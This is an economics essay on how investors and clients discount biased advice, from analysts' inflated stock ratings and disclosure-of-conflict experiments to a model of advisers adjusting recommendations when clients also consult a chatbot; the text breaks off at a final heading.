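Large traders in effect moved each favourable or neutral rating down a step, while small traders took ratings literally. Large traders discounted "strong buy" and "buy" ratings further when the analyst was affiliated, but small traders did not. Large traders also compared each rating with the previous one, selling when an analyst lowered a company to "buy" and buying when an analyst raised one to "buy". Small traders bought in both cases.

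Small traders may not know which analysts are affiliated, since finding out takes effort, but they could still discount all ratings by the average lean, because anyone who follows ratings can see that sells are rare. They could also have relied on brokerage firms that never sell new securities, whose ratings were the least inflated, but they did not react unusually to those firms' ratings. Most individuals who see a hold rating may own no shares in the company and so have nothing to sell, but that would not explain why small traders sold about as heavily as large ones after a sell rating.

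A portfolio that took ratings literally, buying after every buy or strong buy and selling after every sell or strong sell, lagged the market over the next year by 4.5 percent if it followed unaffiliated analysts and by 17.8 percent if it followed affiliated ones. Much of the difference probably arises because affiliated analysts often cover companies that have recently issued shares, and newly issued shares tend to do badly. Among companies that had recently issued shares, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5 percent and following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8 percent, while buying all of the companies returned 15.8 percent.

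Small traders' actual purchases after ratings also underperformed large traders' by 4 to 5 percentage points a year. Some of that gap may come from large traders' better information rather than from how they read ratings.

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson turned these findings into a guide for small investors.

| Analyst's rating | If the analyst is unaffiliated | If the analyst is affiliated |
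|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Hold |
| Buy | Hold | Sell |
| Hold | Sell | Sell, urgently |

The guide fairly summarizes what large traders did, but it is not a way to beat the market. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested a similar strategy, which bought only after strong buys and sold after any other recommendation. It lagged the market by 2.5 percent a year when it followed unaffiliated analysts and by 3.9 percent when it followed affiliated ones. Another suggestion on the same page, to invest regularly in an index fund regardless of analysts' recommendations, fits these returns better.

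### One message for two audiences

Kartik and colleagues work out how far a source will exaggerate when some of its audience is naive. Suppose an analyst reports a number instead of a rating. The true figure is x, and he wants investors' average response to be x + b. A share a of investors are naive and act on his report, x + e. The rest are sophisticated and subtract a discount, d. The average response is then x + e − (1 − a)d, which matches his target if

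e = b + (1 − a)d.

Lying carries no penalty for this analyst, yet he adds back only part of any extra discount, because his exaggeration also raises the response of naive investors, who subtract nothing. The escalation can therefore end. With a bias of 1 and 10 percent of investors naive, he exaggerates by 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 as sophisticated investors catch up with him. The exaggeration comes within 5 percent of its final value after 29 rounds. It settles where the discount equals the exaggeration, at

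e = b/a,

which in this case is 10. Sophisticated investors then act on exactly x, naive investors act on x + 10, and the average is x + 1, which is what he wanted.

The analyst wants investors' estimates to be 1 too high on average. Because 90 percent of investors aren't misled, he has to make each naive investor's estimate 10 too high. If half of the naive investors learn to discount, he exaggerates by 20. Those who learned now get the truth, but the remaining naive investors are twice as far from it as before.

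The table assumes a bias of 1. It also covers a version in which the analyst advises a single client who may be naive. The analyst exaggerates by the same amount in both versions, but his loss differs.

| Share or chance of naive investors | Exaggeration | Total squared error of 100 investors | Analyst's loss, whole market | Analyst's loss, single client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
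| 25% | 4 | 400 | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 19 |

Teaching investors to discount analysts' recommendations helps those who learn. But the sum of investors' unsquared errors stays the same, so it falls on fewer people. If large errors do disproportionate harm, investors as a group can end up worse off until everybody has learned.

These results depend on what the analyst wants. If he cares only about the average, he doesn't mind that no individual investor does what he wants. With a single client he does mind, because a naive client overshoots his target by 9 and a sophisticated one falls short by 1. An analyst who wants as much buying as possible has no target to overshoot, so the naive investors would not restrain him.

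The scale must also have no upper limit. Real ratings stop at strong buy, so the best companies get the same rating as the next best.

Finally, the result requires that the analyst face no penalty for lying. If the analyst also bears the adviser's penalty of k times the square of the exaggeration, the exaggeration is b/(a + k). With a k of 0.5, reducing the naive share from 10 to 5 percent raises the exaggeration only from 1.67 to 1.82. Without the penalty, it would rise from 10 to 20. So if false reports carry a substantial penalty, the remaining naive investors lose little when others learn to correct for the bias.

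The trading data support the model's general picture, in which analysts inflate their ratings, large traders correct for the inflation, and small traders lose money by believing the ratings. The data do not test the formula, which would require comparing audiences with different shares of naive investors. Analysts' earnings forecasts allow a rough version of that comparison.

### Forecasts for the large traders

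Analysts publish earnings forecasts as well as ratings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's follow-up, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007), found that large traders discounted ratings but traded in the direction of changes in forecasts. Small traders followed ratings, and their trades after a forecast change were either unrelated to its direction or went against it.

Comparing ratings with forecasts can also show whether favourable ratings reflect sincere optimism. An analyst who thinks highly of a company should give it both a high rating and a high forecast. Affiliated analysts set 69 percent of their ratings above the average of other analysts' ratings, compared with 54 percent for unaffiliated analysts, but their forecasts were lower than unaffiliated analysts' forecasts. The affiliated analysts with the most favourable ratings gave the lowest forecasts. Among unaffiliated analysts,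 higher ratings went with higher forecasts, as expected if their optimism was sincere.

The low forecasts were not simply honest messages to the professionals. Managers like to announce earnings that beat the forecast, and affiliated analysts' last forecasts before an announcement were more likely to be too low. A company could get both a high rating, which encouraged small investors to buy, and a forecast it could easily beat. Large traders who had learned to adjust ratings down might have needed to adjust these forecasts up.

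Forecasts are not more inflated than ratings, although the b/a formula, applied unchanged, predicts that they should be, because few of the people who act on forecasts are naive. There are probably two reasons for this. First, the penalty for a false forecast is higher than for a false rating, because companies soon publish the actual earnings and analysts whose forecasts are inaccurate are more likely to lose their jobs. Second, the direction of the bias may differ, since managers want high ratings but forecasts they can beat. Analysts seem to put most of their upward exaggeration where naive investors will see it. The data offer little support for the idea that an audience with fewer naive members gets more exaggeration, at least when the audience can check the claims.

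Banks may also gain little from the exaggeration. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite research by Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, who found that analysts respond to pressure to issue favourable ratings but that these ratings do not win their banks more business. As with inflated references, a bank may need favourable ratings just to keep up with competitors.

### The rules of 2002 and the 2003 settlement

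Kartik and colleagues use the model to explain why governments might need to separate analysts from bankers. If all investors were sophisticated, an analyst's bias would only make it harder for the bank to convey information, so the bank would want to remove the bias. When some investors are naive, the bank gains by misleading them and may keep the conflict of interest. Requiring separation then protects naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who recover the truth either way.

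Separating analysts from the bankers can help much only if the analysts exaggerate because of their incentives, not because they are sincerely too optimistic. Affiliated analysts' ratings conflict with their forecasts, which suggests that incentives were at least a large part of the problem.

During the dot-com boom, analysts published favourable research to please their banks' clients. US authorities responded with new rules in 2002 that restricted contact between analysts and bankers, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of that year required safeguards for analysts' independence. Regulators also brought cases against large banks, ten of which settled in 2003 and two more in 2004. These banks, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, paid fines and accepted restrictions on how they produced research. The settlement terms included barriers between research and banking, funding for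 independent research, and standard disclosures (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

The settlement's restrictions have ended. A court relaxed some of them in 2010, and in 2015 FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, adopted Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts (SEC, 2025). The remaining banks asked in 2025 to end the rest. The SEC agreed on 5 December 2025, and the court has since approved the change.

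Cook defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. Rule 2241 applies to more than 250 other firms as well as the banks that settled. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the settlement had also required a chaperone for every communication between analysts and bankers. He pointed to an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought business for a planned share sale in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several settling banks did the same for that sale, so the chaperones had not prevented it. Cook has an interest in the argument because he is president of FINRA, which wrote the replacement rule, but he seems to be right on this example.

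### Whether investors adjusted

Ratings did change for a time. Between 1993 and 2002, analysts whose banks had led or helped lead a company's share sale issued only 154 sell or strong sell ratings, 69 of them in 2002. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, which was under investigation, accounted for 22. But sells of all kinds made up 4.6 percent of ratings on New York Stock Exchange companies in 1993–2002, and 4.9 percent of ratings on S&P 500 companies now. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, but it gives no sign that analysts as a whole have become much more willing to issue sell ratings.

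The reforms mainly aimed to reduce the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, which can narrow without the change showing in the overall figures. They left other reasons for favourable ratings largely in place, including commissions, access to managers and analysts' freedom to cover companies they like. Investors would therefore be wrong to stop discounting recommendations altogether because of the reforms.

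Early evidence suggests that small traders did not adjust much in either direction. Malmendier and Shanthikumar repeated their 2004 tests for each year up to 2002, when the new rules and the scandals were prominent in the news. In every year, small traders still reacted more favourably than large ones to strong buys, buys and holds, and corrected less for affiliation. If small traders take ratings literally, they gain from more honest ratings without having to learn anything.

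Large traders have more to relearn. Suppose that, in the numerical model, reform halves the analyst's bias from 1 to 0.5 while 10 percent of investors remain naive. The exaggeration should eventually fall from 10 to 5. But if sophisticated investors keep subtracting 10, an analyst who exaggerates by only 5 leaves their estimates 5 too low and the average estimate 4 too low, so his best response is to exaggerate by 9.5. Even if sophisticated investors update their discount every round, the exaggeration takes seven rounds to fall halfway to 5. Ratings can therefore stay inflated for some time after the incentive to inflate them has weakened, because investors are still correcting for the old bias.

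Investors can avoid some of this by comparing ratings with one another instead of estimating the bias. When 59 percent of ratings are buys, a hold places a company below most others, whatever the analyst's motives. In the 2004 paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude from earlier research that the order of ratings is informative even though their level is too high. Investors who use the order only have to keep track of how common each rating is, whereas those who follow Hanson's guide have to know when analysts become more honest, or they will start selling companies that deserve a hold.

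## Advisers made to disclose their conflicts of interest

Small traders may have trusted affiliated analysts because they did not know which analysts were affiliated. Disclosure rules are meant to fix this by making advisers reveal their conflicts of interest, which are situations where an adviser could gain by neglecting a professional duty. Such rules in the US cover stock analysts and auditors, among others. An audience that learns of a conflict can start to discount the advice, but the adviser knows this and may change the advice in response.

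### The jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what advisers and audiences do after a disclosure. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, one per round, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms before handing them to the estimators.

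One randomly drawn round counted for payment. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. In one group, advisers earned money on the same terms, and the forms said so. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, from $1 for a guess at least 50 cents too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. In the other, the form did not mention the adviser's pay.

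Advisers also gave a private estimate of each jar and earned up to $2 if it was accurate. The difference between an adviser's suggestion and private estimate shows how much the adviser exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
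| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

These averages leave out two suggestions from one adviser with a disclosed conflict, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew of the conflict also discounted the advice more, but not by enough. Suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between suggestion and guess widened by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance. Estimators' errors grew by 30 percent. They earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Announcing the true values in the last three rounds did not help the estimators.

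The jars were a poor test of whether estimators undercorrected, because nearly everyone undervalued the coins. The jars held $18.16 on average, so estimators who knew of the conflict were almost exactly right on average. Their errors were larger because their guesses were more scattered. Cain therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth. Disclosure made the errors larger by that measure too.

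### House prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, switched to house prices, which people judge better. According to the dissertation, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers also saw each house's tax valuation and the prices of similar homes. Each adviser advised the same estimator on all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

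Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by about $31,000 when it was hidden and by about $52,000 when they disclosed it. Estimators took off about $11,000 in the first case and $26,000 in the second, so disclosure raised the share of the exaggeration they removed from about a third to a half. They would have had to remove about 61 percent of the larger exaggeration to end up no worse off. With disclosure, estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant loss. Their estimates also rose by about $8,000, but that difference could be due to chance.

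The effect on advisers is better established than the harm to advisees. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by the Cornell researcher Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made advisees' estimates higher or less accurate, or that it made advisees discount the advice more.

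### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations: strategic exaggeration to offset an expected discount, and moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead an audience that has been warned. In the formula that includes a cost of lying, k, strategic exaggeration corresponds to a larger expected discount, d, and moral licensing to a smaller k.

If a warning only made the adviser expect a larger discount, his exaggeration would rise for a time, then settle back at b/k as the listener adjusted. If the warning halved k, his exaggeration would settle at twice that level. The experiments lasted only four or six rounds, too few to tell the two effects apart by where exaggeration settles.

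Follow-up studies looked at each explanation separately. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected people to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for licensing was stronger. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, though that study measured what people find acceptable, not how much more they exaggerate as a result.

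Loewenstein and colleagues also doubt that strategic exaggeration makes sense, because an adviser who can earn more by exaggerating more would presumably exaggerate as much as possible before any disclosure.

The pay schedules may have given the coin advisers a reason to exaggerate more when they expected estimators to discount their advice. Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by only $3.32 on average, though exaggerating by just over $5 would have earned them the top prize if the estimator trusted them. Something, perhaps conscience, was already holding them back. Suppose one of them stops at $3 because another 50 cents of exaggeration would bring only 50 cents more in pay, which is not worth the discomfort. If he then expects the estimator to take off $2, he expects her guess to be only $1 too high. Another 50 cents of exaggeration would now bring him 90 cents, so he has more to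 gain by going further.

The coin advisers' pay rose in shrinking steps, so a discount made further exaggeration more profitable. The house advisers' pay rose in growing steps, up to a top prize for estimates at least $50,000 too high. An adviser who exaggerated by $30,000 to a trusting estimator could earn 60 cents more by adding $5,000. If he expected her to take off $20,000, the same $5,000 would earn him only 20 cents more. Expecting a discount should therefore have led an adviser held back by conscience to exaggerate less, and only one determined to win the top prize to exaggerate more to make up for it. House advisers exaggerated more anyway, so licensing probably contributed, unless many were aiming for the top prize.

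Outside the laboratory, discounting an adviser's claims should increase his exaggeration most when he has a target to reach, such as a sale that earns a fixed commission, rather than when he wants the audience's estimate to be as high as possible, as company managers do.

Advisers may also exaggerate by more than is needed to offset the audience's discount. Cain notes that they might overestimate the discount or deliberately exceed it to leave a margin. In the house experiment, disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $20,000 more, while estimators increased their discount by only about $14,000. This looks like overcorrection by the source, but some of the $20,000 may be due to licensing, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing, and the main experiments did not measure what discount advisers expected.

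### Senders who overestimate their audience's bias

*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) did ask senders what they expected, but about a different distortion, people's tendency to find news more believable when it favours their political party. Thaler recruited 750 American social media users, half as senders and half as receivers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a higher or lower rate than US citizens. Receivers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer and chose a true or a false message for each belief a receiver might hold. Receivers then rated the chance that the message was true. Some senders stood to gain from a high rating, and others did not.

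Senders who gained from seeming truthful sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than senders with no stake, an increase of about a third. The increase came mainly from cases where the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party. Among senders with no stake, the receiver's party made no difference.

Senders who gained from high ratings predicted that initially undecided receivers would rate a message 30 points higher if it suited the receivers' party than if it did not. The actual gap was 11.4 points, and part of it arose because Democrats and Republicans began with different beliefs. Senders therefore tailored their messages to a bias at least two and a half times as large as the real one. Receivers did not notice the tailoring, and rated senders about equally truthful whether or not the senders gained from high ratings.

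Thaler's second experiment ruled out the alternative explanation that senders were anticipating suspicion of themselves, by having a computer write the messages. Receivers judged which of two computer messages was true, and senders only chose which one to bet on. Senders with a stake still chose the false message 14.5 points more often when it suited the receiver's party. Most were also willing to give up some pay to learn the receiver's party, and they used that knowledge to choose more false messages. Thaler (2025), a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusions.

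Thaler's senders wanted people to believe them, whereas a conflicted adviser wants people to act in a certain way. Thaler's result shows that sources can badly misjudge an audience, but not that advisers who disclose a conflict expect too large a discount. Misjudgement can also make senders more honest. In *Why Don't People Lie More* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), senders recorded true and false video messages about news events. They wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable, and most of those trying to persuade told the truth even when they could earn more by lying.

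### Why audiences take off too little

From the note on the coin forms, estimators could tell which direction the adviser's pay would bias him. To discount his advice correctly, they also needed to know how much the pay would lead a typical adviser to exaggerate, and how much more he would exaggerate because of the note itself. They had no way to learn either in six rounds. Cain suggests that people also misunderstand how conflicts of interest work. They look for deliberate corruption and overlook advisers who sincerely come to believe what it pays them to believe. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies influence doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being influenced.

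Even people who know that a number is worthless have trouble ignoring it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. Those with higher numbers tended to guess later years. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning helps by asking 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up, some that it came from someone trying to push them down, and some that it was random. The figures strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect.

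Some audiences also take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required them to disclose. Wanting to believe the message weakens scepticism too. In Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism*, receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical reading would have hurt their self-image.

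People may correct their beliefs and still follow bad advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied this in six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one design, in which choosers picked one of two dice games, A or B. Game A was worth more than twice as much to them, but some advisers earned something only if the chooser picked B. When a conflicted adviser recommended B, 52 percent of choosers complied if the conflict was hidden and 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

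This pressure depends on the adviser knowing that the chooser knows about the conflict. Choosers were far less likely to take the bad advice when a third party told them about the conflict without the adviser's knowledge. They were also less likely to take it when they chose in private or after a delay. The effect should therefore be strongest face to face, as in a doctor's office, and weak for someone reading an analyst's report at home.

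### Audiences that take off too much

In the coin experiment, the estimators whose advisers had no conflict were too cautious. They were told on their forms that the adviser's pay depended on how accurate the estimator's guess was, and the suggestions were already $1.68 too low on average. They still guessed about $2.30 below the suggestions, which took them further from the truth. They may have trusted their own brief look at the jar more than the advice.

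Disclosure can also make people suspicious of good advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 participants in which advisers gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. Disclosure damaged the relationship between adviser and advisee, an effect they call the disclosure penalty. The honest referee's student was harmed by the same kind of suspicion.

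Researchers can rarely tell whether an audience outside the laboratory discounts advice too much, because they don't know how biased the advice is. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised survey of economists and the US public to measure how much an author's financial, professional or ideological stake lowers the credibility of economics research. Judging whether that discount is too large would also require knowing how much such stakes distort the research.

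### When disclosure harms rational listeners

Disclosure can do harm even if nobody makes a mistake. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare cheap talk when the listener knows the adviser's bias with cheap talk when she does not. In many cases the adviser and the listener both do better when the bias stays hidden.

The adviser with a bias of 0.12 who could say only "low" or "high" shows why. Suppose the listener doesn't know whether he wants a higher or a lower action than the facts support, and thinks the two equally likely. If he wants a higher one, he says "high" whenever the figure is above 0.38. If he wants a lower one, he says "high" only when the figure is above 0.62. She can't tell which he wants, so she acts on about 0.26 after "low" and 0.74 after "high". Neither type of adviser gains by switching words, and her mean squared error is 0.028.

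If the adviser has to disclose an upward bias, the boundary moves from 0.38 to 0.26, where it was when she knew his bias from the start. Her error rises to 0.035, and the adviser's average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.050. With a bias of 0.3, disclosure would end communication, while an adviser with a hidden bias would still remove about 30 percent of her uncertainty with two words.

The example depends on the listener not knowing the direction of the bias, but a home buyer can usually guess which way a seller's agent leans without a disclosure. It also depends on lying having no downside for the source. Company managers do face a downside when they inflate a report, and investors gain from knowing their incentives.

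Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, find that disclosure can also do harm when advisers can stay silent but cannot lie. Their example is a salesperson who may or may not know whether a homeowner should buy or lease solar panels. If the homeowner knows which option earns him more, she suspects that his silence hides bad news about that option. When he is silent only because he doesn't know, her suspicion moves her away from what would otherwise be her best guess. Disclosure hurts her on balance if his bias is small and he is unlikely to know which option is better for her, but helps her if he always knows.

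### Advisers who can avoid the conflict

In the coin and house experiments, advisers could not refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let them refuse it. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, and advisees had to estimate the number after seeing only nine of the dots. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure again made advice more biased. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

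In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the advisee's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted $10 option was chosen by 63 percent of advisers when their choice would stay hidden, and by 33 percent when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without it, and the share of advisees who came within 10 dots of the right number rose from 14 to 35 percent.

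Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Most who refused gave ethical reasons. Advisers who accepted the conflict and disclosed it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who accepted it without disclosing it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure makes people feel licensed to exaggerate only when they did not choose the conflict.

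In a third experiment, with university alumni, 39 percent accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden and 16 percent when they had to disclose it. When disclosure was voluntary, and advisees would learn if the adviser had chosen not to disclose, 23 percent accepted it. These results apply to conflicts that people can turn down, such as a doctor's gifts from drug companies. A doctor who is paid for each procedure cannot easily avoid the conflict, so the earlier experiments are a better guide to such cases.

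Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Students paid to encourage high estimates of the value of a jar of coins probably had the self-interested norm in mind, so disclosure may increase bias less in conscientious professionals than it did in those students.

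Evidence on repeated dealings is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another experiment with jars, in which clients rated their advisers. Concern for these ratings kept the advice honest when the conflict was hidden, but advisers skewed their estimates once they had to disclose it. Cain describes an experiment by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure at first made advice worse and then, as players gained experience, made it less biased. Players in that experiment could detect every lie because everyone learned after each round what the adviser had known, information that house buyers and patients seldom get.

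Disclosure can make advice worse only if the adviser has room to exaggerate further. An analyst who already rates a company "strong buy" has none, so a disclosure on the report may help some readers and can hardly make the rating worse. When advisers do exaggerate more, the harm can spread beyond the people who read the disclosure. Someone who repeats an adviser's suggestion without the disclosure passes on the extra exaggeration to a person who has no reason to discount it. In *The paradox of disclosure*, a review of these unintended effects, Sah (2023) argues that policy should move from disclosing conflicts to resolving them.

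## An adviser whose client also asks a chatbot

A client who doubts her adviser can get a second opinion from a chatbot in seconds, instead of guessing how much to discount his advice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. The adviser can often predict the chatbot's opinion by asking a chatbot the same question.

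In a 2026 model of this situation, the adviser knows what the client's AI assistant will say but not whether she will ask it. He recommends a number, and she combines it with her initial guess, or prior, and with the assistant's answer if she asked for one. Like the cheap-talk adviser, he can recommend any number without penalty, and his loss is the square of the gap between her decision and his target.

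### What the adviser should recommend

Suppose the adviser wants the client to end up at 100, her prior is also 100, and the assistant's answer is 80. The client takes a simple average of her prior and whatever advice she gets. If the adviser recommends 100 and she asks the assistant, she ends up at about 93. If he is sure that she will ask, he recommends 120, because the average of 100, 120 and 80 is 100. If there is an even chance that she will ask, his best recommendation is about 106, which leaves her near 95 if she asks and near 103 if she doesn't.

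The general rule is

recommendation = T + (T − m)/a + D × (T − c),

where T is his target, m is her prior, c is the assistant's answer, and a is the weight she gives him divided by the weight she gives her prior. The second term offsets her prior. If it were 90 instead of 100, he would add 10 points, whether or not she asked the assistant. The last term moves his recommendation away from the assistant's answer, by D points for every point of disagreement, and

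D = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p).

Here p is the chance that she asks the assistant, and t is her relative trust in it, the weight she gives it divided by the combined weight she gives her prior and the adviser. In the example, a is 1 and t is one half, so D is 1 when she always asks and 0.31 when she asks half the time.

| Chance that she asks | Recommendation | Decision if she asks | Decision if she doesn't | Adviser's average loss |
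|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | – | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 102.6 | 94.2 | 101.3 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 106.2 | 95.4 | 103.1 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 108 | 96 | 104 | 16 |
| 90% | 116 | 98.7 | 108 | 8 |
| 100% | 120 | 100 | – | 0 |

The shift grows with the chance that the client has asked the chatbot, but slowly at first. Adding a point to the adviser's recommendation moves a client who has asked by a third of a point and one who hasn't by half a point, so the shift pushes the second client off target faster than it brings the first one back.

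As the client's trust in the assistant grows, the adviser at first shifts his recommendation more, because he has more to offset, and later shifts it less. If there is an even chance that she consults the assistant, his recommendation peaks at about 108, when she gives the assistant 2.8 times as much weight as she gives him. At ten times the weight, he recommends only 105, because he has a twelfth of the influence over a client who has asked, and a larger shift would mostly mislead clients who haven't. If he were certain that she would ask, the shift would keep growing with her trust, and at ten times the weight he would have to recommend 300.

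### Why uncertainty hurts the adviser

The adviser loses nothing if his client always asks the chatbot or never does, because he can then choose a number that brings her exactly to his target. When he doesn't know whether she will ask, no single number is right for both cases. In the example, his loss is greatest when there is a 60 percent chance that she asks, and he then misses his target by 4 points whether she asks or not.

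His loss also keeps rising with her trust in the assistant, even after the shift has begun to shrink. If she believes that the assistant knows things about her that he doesn't, she trusts it more and him less. If she thinks that half of her uncertainty concerns such personal matters, and there is an even chance that she consults the assistant, he recommends about 111 and his loss doubles to 32. Her belief has this effect whether or not the assistant really knows her better.

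An adviser who dislikes departing from his real view will shift his recommendation less. With the aversion to lying from the earlier example, a k of 0.5, he would recommend about 101.6 instead of 106. The aversion restrains him strongly because each point of distortion moves his client's decision by only a third or a half of a point.

He could instead recommend exactly 100 and try to earn more trust, for example by getting a certificate. If the certificate doubled the weight she gives him, his loss would fall to 12.5, not counting the certificate's price, compared with 15.4 from the best shift.

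### Advisers who want the truth and advisers who want a sale

The formula is the same whether the adviser's target is the true value or whatever suits him. If the truth is 100 and the assistant is wrong, his shift protects the client from its error. If the truth is 80 and he would gain from a decision of 100, the same shift cancels the effect of the assistant's correct answer. A client whom he knows to have asked the assistant then still decides on 100, as she would have without it.

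In both cases, clients who don't ask the chatbot end up 3 points higher than they would if nobody could ask it. Like the small investors who took analysts' ratings literally, they bear part of the harm from a message adjusted for other people.

Whether a client should tell her adviser that she has also asked a chatbot therefore depends on his motives. If he wants her to decide correctly, telling him moves her decision from 95 to the correct 100. If he wants her to choose 100 when the truth is 80, telling him moves her decision 5 points further from the truth.

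Telling an adviser about the chatbot may also offend him. Monash University's *Revealed* describes research by Gerri Spassova and a colleague, who found that advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted AI, even for background information. The advisers thought AI was much inferior to themselves and felt insulted by the comparison. Spassova recommends that clients not mention consulting AI for now, especially to a new adviser. The research consisted of four experiments in which participants read imagined scenarios. According to PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*, only the first used people with real experience of advising. The model doesn't account for the possibility that an offended adviser may put in less effort.

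### Sixty-nine city managers

In an online forecasting experiment by the same researchers, 69 people each played a city manager for 32 scored rounds as part of a university course assignment. They forecast such things as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice and then entered a final forecast. Labels attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, which stood for the adviser, to a personal AI assistant or to a human expert, but the researchers had fixed every recommendation beforehand.

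Participants who saw advice from both AI systems gave about 35 percent of the weight in their final forecasts to their own first guess, 37 percent to the city's system and 28 percent to the personal assistant. These weights are close to the equal weights in the example. An adviser who faced them and was sure that the client would ask the assistant should offset about three quarters of the gap between the assistant's advice and his own target.

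In ten of the rounds, participants who wanted the personal assistant's advice had to type a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 20 percent when it had ten characters and the time limit was shorter. But people differed a great deal. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 participants obtained the advice both times, 28 never did and 12 did only once. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, about 34 would have done so only once. An adviser who learned his clients' habits could therefore predict who would consult the assistant much better than he could from the average rate, and would lose less.

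In the last rounds, the city's system followed an offsetting rule. If the personal assistant's number was 30 below the true outcome, the system recommended a number 30 above the outcome, so that the average of the two was exactly right. Under this rule, participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the city's system did not adjust for the assistant. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction in error of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5.

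Some error remained under the rule, mainly because participants held on to their own first guesses, which the rule ignored. The formula's second term is meant to correct for this. The test also made the adviser's task easier than it would be in practice, because the rule used the true outcome, which no real adviser knows, and the comparison covered only rounds in which the assistant's advice appeared automatically, so there was no uncertainty about whether participants had consulted it.

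### How real advisers respond to second opinions

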